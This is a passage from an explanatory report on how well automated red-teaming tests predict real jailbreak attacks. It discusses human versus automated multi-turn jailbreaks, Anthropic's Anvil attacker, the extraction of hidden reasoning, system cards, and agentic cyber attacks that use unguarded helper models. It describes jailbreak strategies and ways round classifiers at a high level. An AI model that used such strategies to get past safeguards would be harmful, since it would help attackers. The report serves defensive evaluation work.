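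In the main experiments, the accepted methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks. The check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a noticeable decline.

Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure. Automated researchers have nothing to optimise in those cases, so someone has to discover the failure before anyone can repair it.

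## Which tests best predict attacks by people on deployed models

Developers run automated attacks on a model to learn what people will be able to make it do once it is public. A test is useful if it ranks models in the same order that human attackers would, or if it finds the weaknesses that people would find. A 2024 study from the data company Scale AI found that the automated attacks then in common use poorly predicted what skilled people could do.

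### People against six automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked Llama 3 8B through a chat window. The model had one of four defences that had done well against automated attacks. The red-teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours listed in HarmBench. Each person had 30 minutes per behaviour and no information about anyone else's attempt. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second person tried, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Finally, GPT-4o checked the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved.

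The researchers compared these results with six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded. People's success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defences with public weights. On the fourth, a closed model called CYGNET, people broke 70.4% of the behaviours, while the paper that introduced CYGNET had reported 0% for automated attacks.

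The comparison was fair in some respects. The same classifier instructions applied to both sides, and people also reviewed the automated successes. Two of the six automated attacks could use the model's internals, which the human testers could not see. But the human testers could hold conversations, while the automated attacks used single prompts. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo because its code was not yet public. The study therefore cannot show whether the human testers did better because they were human or because they had more turns. Li and colleagues also warn against directly comparing the CYGNET figures, which come from two different setups.

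About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the red-teamers to try single-turn attacks. Ha and colleagues later packed the study's 537 successful conversations into single prompts, which worked about as often on other models. Automated multi-turn attacks also find some of the same weaknesses, since Crescendo later got past circuit breakers, one of the study's four defences, about half the time.

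Even with these problems, the study gives good reason not to rank defences by automated single-turn tests. CYGNET looked stronger than circuit breakers against automated attacks, but people broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers. The automated attacks also had more trouble than people did with some kinds of harm, such as harassment and bullying.

The study is weaker evidence of how long a defence would last. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, but the 30-minute limit excluded any that would have taken longer. Defences that were broken less often did not necessarily take longer to break.

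Li and colleagues also tested machine unlearning, which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. On 43 biosecurity questions, human testers beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points. This comparison was less even, because the testers, who spent 240 hours in all, had no time limit and could choose which questions to work on.

### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Human testing on this scale is slow, so developers still use automated attacks instead. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype safeguard that withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%, and Anthropic's evidence that it was about as robust as the prototype came from synthetic tests. This evidence supports that conclusion only if synthetic attacks resemble human ones closely enough.

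The developers used human red teamers again for a later system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack drew answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. Under this strict definition of success, an attack that worked on seven of the questions would not have counted, although those seven answers could be very dangerous.

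Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, allowed a more direct comparison between people and software. Anthropic ran bug bounties against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and gave Anvil the same eight questions. For each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the company compared Anvil's result with the best human submission. Anvil did better in 23 pairs and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

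The 24 pairs are not 24 independent tests, because an attack that works on one generation of classifier may also work on the next. Comparing only the best results also favours whichever side makes more attempts. But 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average at the same number of requests, so volume alone does not explain the result. Anvil also did better at finding universal jailbreaks, templates that work on many questions with small changes. Its three candidates were more severe than the two best that people found, on average and in the worst case.

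However, severity is a matter of judgement. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft of one for comment. An outside panel might have scored some pairs differently, but it would have to disagree often to overturn a result of 23 to 0.

The kind of jailbreak matters as much as its severity for predicting real attacks. Anthropic sampled the human and automated attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 clusters of similar strategies.

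| Who used the strategy | Clusters | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| **People and Anvil** | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score in 21 |
| **People only** | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| **Anvil only** | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People used 48 of the strategies and Anvil used 36. Anvil reproduced 30 of the 48 human strategies, or 63%, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed the other 18. Those 18 tended to be weaker, so Anvil was better at showing how much harm an attacker could do than at showing everything attackers would try. The counts are approximate because a strategy missing from a sample may still appear in the full records. Claude was also both the attacker and the model that sorted the attacks, and another model might have grouped them differently.

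Bounty hunters are only stand-ins for malicious users. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks them to look for universal jailbreaks, while a malicious user may need just one answer and has no reason to report the jailbreak that produced it. According to 智东西, Anvil has tools for reading classifier scores, whereas outside attackers normally learn only whether a request went through. Anthropic has also given these scores to government red-teamers, who used them to refine their attacks. Seeing the scores helps a developer find weaknesses sooner, but the number of requests a tester needs with them is a poor estimate of how many an outsider would need.

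Anvil's results also depend on the model that runs it, and stronger Claude models generally succeed more often. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, most at the first request. An outsider would therefore need a capable model without such safeguards. Anvil's current results may overstate what attackers who lack such a model can do, and may also understate what attackers will be able to do in a year, with better models and the product still in use.

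### Replayed attacks, adaptive attacks and real traffic

The most direct check on a test is whether its results change along with the success of real attacks. Anthropic tried this with a different safeguard, a classifier that keeps a model from revealing its hidden reasoning. The test tasks came from mathematics, science and programming, and an attack counted as successful if the leaked reasoning was complete enough to pass a set threshold.

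Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. After sending as many requests as the experts, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks each found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was speed and coverage.

Anthropic then followed successive versions of the classifier in three ways:

- **Replayed attacks** send a fixed set of requests again and count how many the classifier misses.
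- **Adaptive attacks** let Anvil change its requests in response to the defence. To save time, Anthropic started 79 sessions from strategies that had already worked on particular tasks. This cut a day's testing to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order.
- **Real traffic** shows how often people's attempts to extract hidden reasoning through the API succeed.

The table gives the results that 智东西 reports.

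| Test | What it measures | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replayed attacks** | Share that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| **Adaptive attacks, Opus 5.5** | Requests before half the sessions succeeded | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| **Adaptive attacks, Fable 5.1** | Requests before half the sessions succeeded | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| **Real traffic, Opus 5** | Share of extractions that succeeded | 18.6% | 8.1% |
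| **Real traffic, Fable 5.1** | Share of extractions that succeeded | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The miss rate for replayed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, while adaptive attacks became only three to three and a half times as expensive. Real attacks on Opus 5 fell by a little more than half. A developer looking only at the replayed attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved, although about one real extraction attempt in twelve still succeeded on that model. Adaptive testing showed a smaller improvement than replay, as it did when Samvelyan and colleagues repeated their search on a retrained model.

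Real attacks stopped succeeding on Fable 5.1, whose safeguard is harder to break, but Anvil could still get through with enough requests. This difference may exist because few people are willing to send thousands of requests.

Anthropic says it made other improvements to its defences during the same period, so it cannot credit Anvil with the whole fall in real attacks. This also weakens the evidence that Anvil predicts real attacks. If a change outside the classifier, such as closing suspicious accounts, caused most of the fall, the real success rate would have dropped whatever Anvil's tests had shown, and the agreement between them would be partly luck. A developer could check this by sending a random share of traffic through the old classifier while keeping everything else the same, though this would leave a known weakness open during the experiment.

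Real traffic is also an imperfect measure, because a developer can count only the attacks it recognises. If a monitoring system spots 900 of 1,000 attempts, and none of those 900 succeeds but half of the other 100 do, the measured success rate is 0% and the true rate is 5%. Skilled attackers may also move to methods that the monitoring does not yet cover, leaving the less skilled ones in the statistics.

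*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to recognise attacks in practice. After each reply, Anthropic asks Claude to assess briefly whether the conversation is harmful. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. They have also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so earlier counts of real attacks must have been too low.

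A false alarm rate of 1%, though low for a classifier, is high for counting rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, ten million conversations would contain 1,000 harmful ones. Self-assessment would flag about 780 of these, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to sort the flagged conversations, perhaps starting with those Claude gives the highest priority, before comparing real attacks with a test.

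### What system cards report

Most of what the public learns about a new model's safety comes from its system card, a report the developer publishes with the model. Cisco's researchers want companies to publish single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates side by side. Anthropic's recent cards at least discuss the two kinds of test separately.

Single-turn and multi-turn tests can give different results for the same model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In multi-turn tests, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Someone who saw only one of these results could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

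Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also covers single-turn and multi-turn behaviour separately. It reports that the model kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful single-turn requests while refusing few harmless ones.

These evaluations mainly measure how a model handles sensitive requests, not how well it withstands a determined attacker. The Mythos 5.1 card does provide evidence about attacks, reporting that Anthropic had not found a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched and for how long.

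A card may also describe a model that behaves differently from the product people use. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harm. A company that builds its own product on the model may write different instructions, or none about safety, and its users would then be using a model that behaves more like the one in the basic test. The shop in the earlier example would learn more from attacking its own bot than from reading the card.

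What counts as a failure can also change between models. Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, but it is allowed to help users find vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. Getting Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code is therefore not a jailbreak. If two cards used the same list of cyber requests but different policies, a higher compliance rate could mean either a weaker safeguard or a more permissive policy.

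The cards increasingly treat actions as a separate subject. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the order of Anthropic's newest card, which has one chapter on safeguards and harmlessness and another on agentic safety. The agentic safety chapter covers malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection against agents.

### When success is an action

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns, according to Zhang and colleagues. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, argue that developers should therefore test a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and then have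 cyber experts judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

Scale AI's own published results come from a simpler test. People wrote its 1,849 single-turn prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. In September 2026, the company ran the prompts on six models. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if its purpose was to help an attack and it was specific enough to act on.

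The success rates ranged from under 1% to 44%, which is good evidence that models differ greatly in what they will answer. The rates do not show which model would be most useful to an attacker, because a capable model that answers 1% of the prompts may do serious damage, while a less capable one that answers 44% may write code that does not work.

Scale AI's scoring system for its human red teams partly measures that. Graders rate the user's request before seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

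The two ratings together determine how serious the failure is. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but critical if the user had named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool are scored the same as one complete answer.

Giving a model tools also changes which attacks work. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested three conversational attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench behaviours, first in plain conversation and then with simulated tools. The target could call harmless tools normally, but dangerous tools only recorded the attempt. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show how well results in plain conversation predicted success with tools.

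| Attack | Success without tools | Success with tools | With tools, where the attack had worked without them | With tools, where it had failed without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crescendo** | 91.0% | 78.0% | 80% | 61% |
| **ActorAttack** | 51.0% | 56.0% | 69% | 43% |
| **X-Teaming** | 76.0% | 55.5% | 58% | 48% |

Between 43% and 61% of the behaviours that had seemed safe in conversation without tools failed once the model had tools (last column). These figures would be close to zero if conversation without tools were a reliable guide. For X-Teaming, the result without tools hardly helped predict the result with tools.

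Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the attacker's messages vary between runs and Dou and Yang did not report a second run without tools for comparison. Crescendo's 61% comes from only 18 behaviours. The target was one small model, and the judge still scored how fully it complied with the harmful request, not whether an action had caused damage. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

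When success is a real action in a test environment, a program can check it. According to 智东西, Anthropic tested Anvil this way with four sets of cyber tasks. In one, the target model had to exploit old flaws in open-source software and read a protected marker. Success depends on whether the model read the marker, so no judge has to decide whether a reply sounds dangerous.

Such a test has a problem of its own, because a model may fail from lack of skill and not because a safeguard stopped it. Anthropic dealt with this by running the tasks with the safeguards on and off. If $N_{\text{on}}$ and $N_{\text{off}}$ are the numbers of messages the attacker needs in each case, the safeguards multiply the attacker's work by

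$$W = \frac{N_{\text{on}}}{N_{\text{off}}}$$

Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. Anvil still got Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks, and the hardest set averaged about 2,800 messages per task. The safeguards may still stop an attacker who gives up after an hour, and a long series of attempts gives a monitoring system more chances to notice. A success rate alone would miss these benefits and make the safeguards look almost useless.

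The choice of automated attacker also made a large difference to the measured success rate. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks in one of Anthropic's internal sets, and the company's best earlier system completed 75. A developer with only the older system would have estimated the success rate at 60% instead of 95%.

Anthropic also invited outside experts to attack four guarded model endpoints using six of these tasks. They tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and endpoint and reported success in 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. It did not count those nine because its definition required the guarded model to complete every step itself. The experts therefore had two valid successes, while Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations, taking between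 half an hour and three and a half hours.

The strict definition suits measuring one model's safeguards, since a developer cannot fix another company's model. But real attackers have no reason to follow it, and the experts' choice suggests that skilled people will combine models when they can. To measure that risk, a developer could run each task with the unguarded helper alone and then with both models together. If the helper completes 20% of the tasks alone and 50% with the guarded model, the guarded model has added 30 percentage points, even if it never completes an attack by itself.
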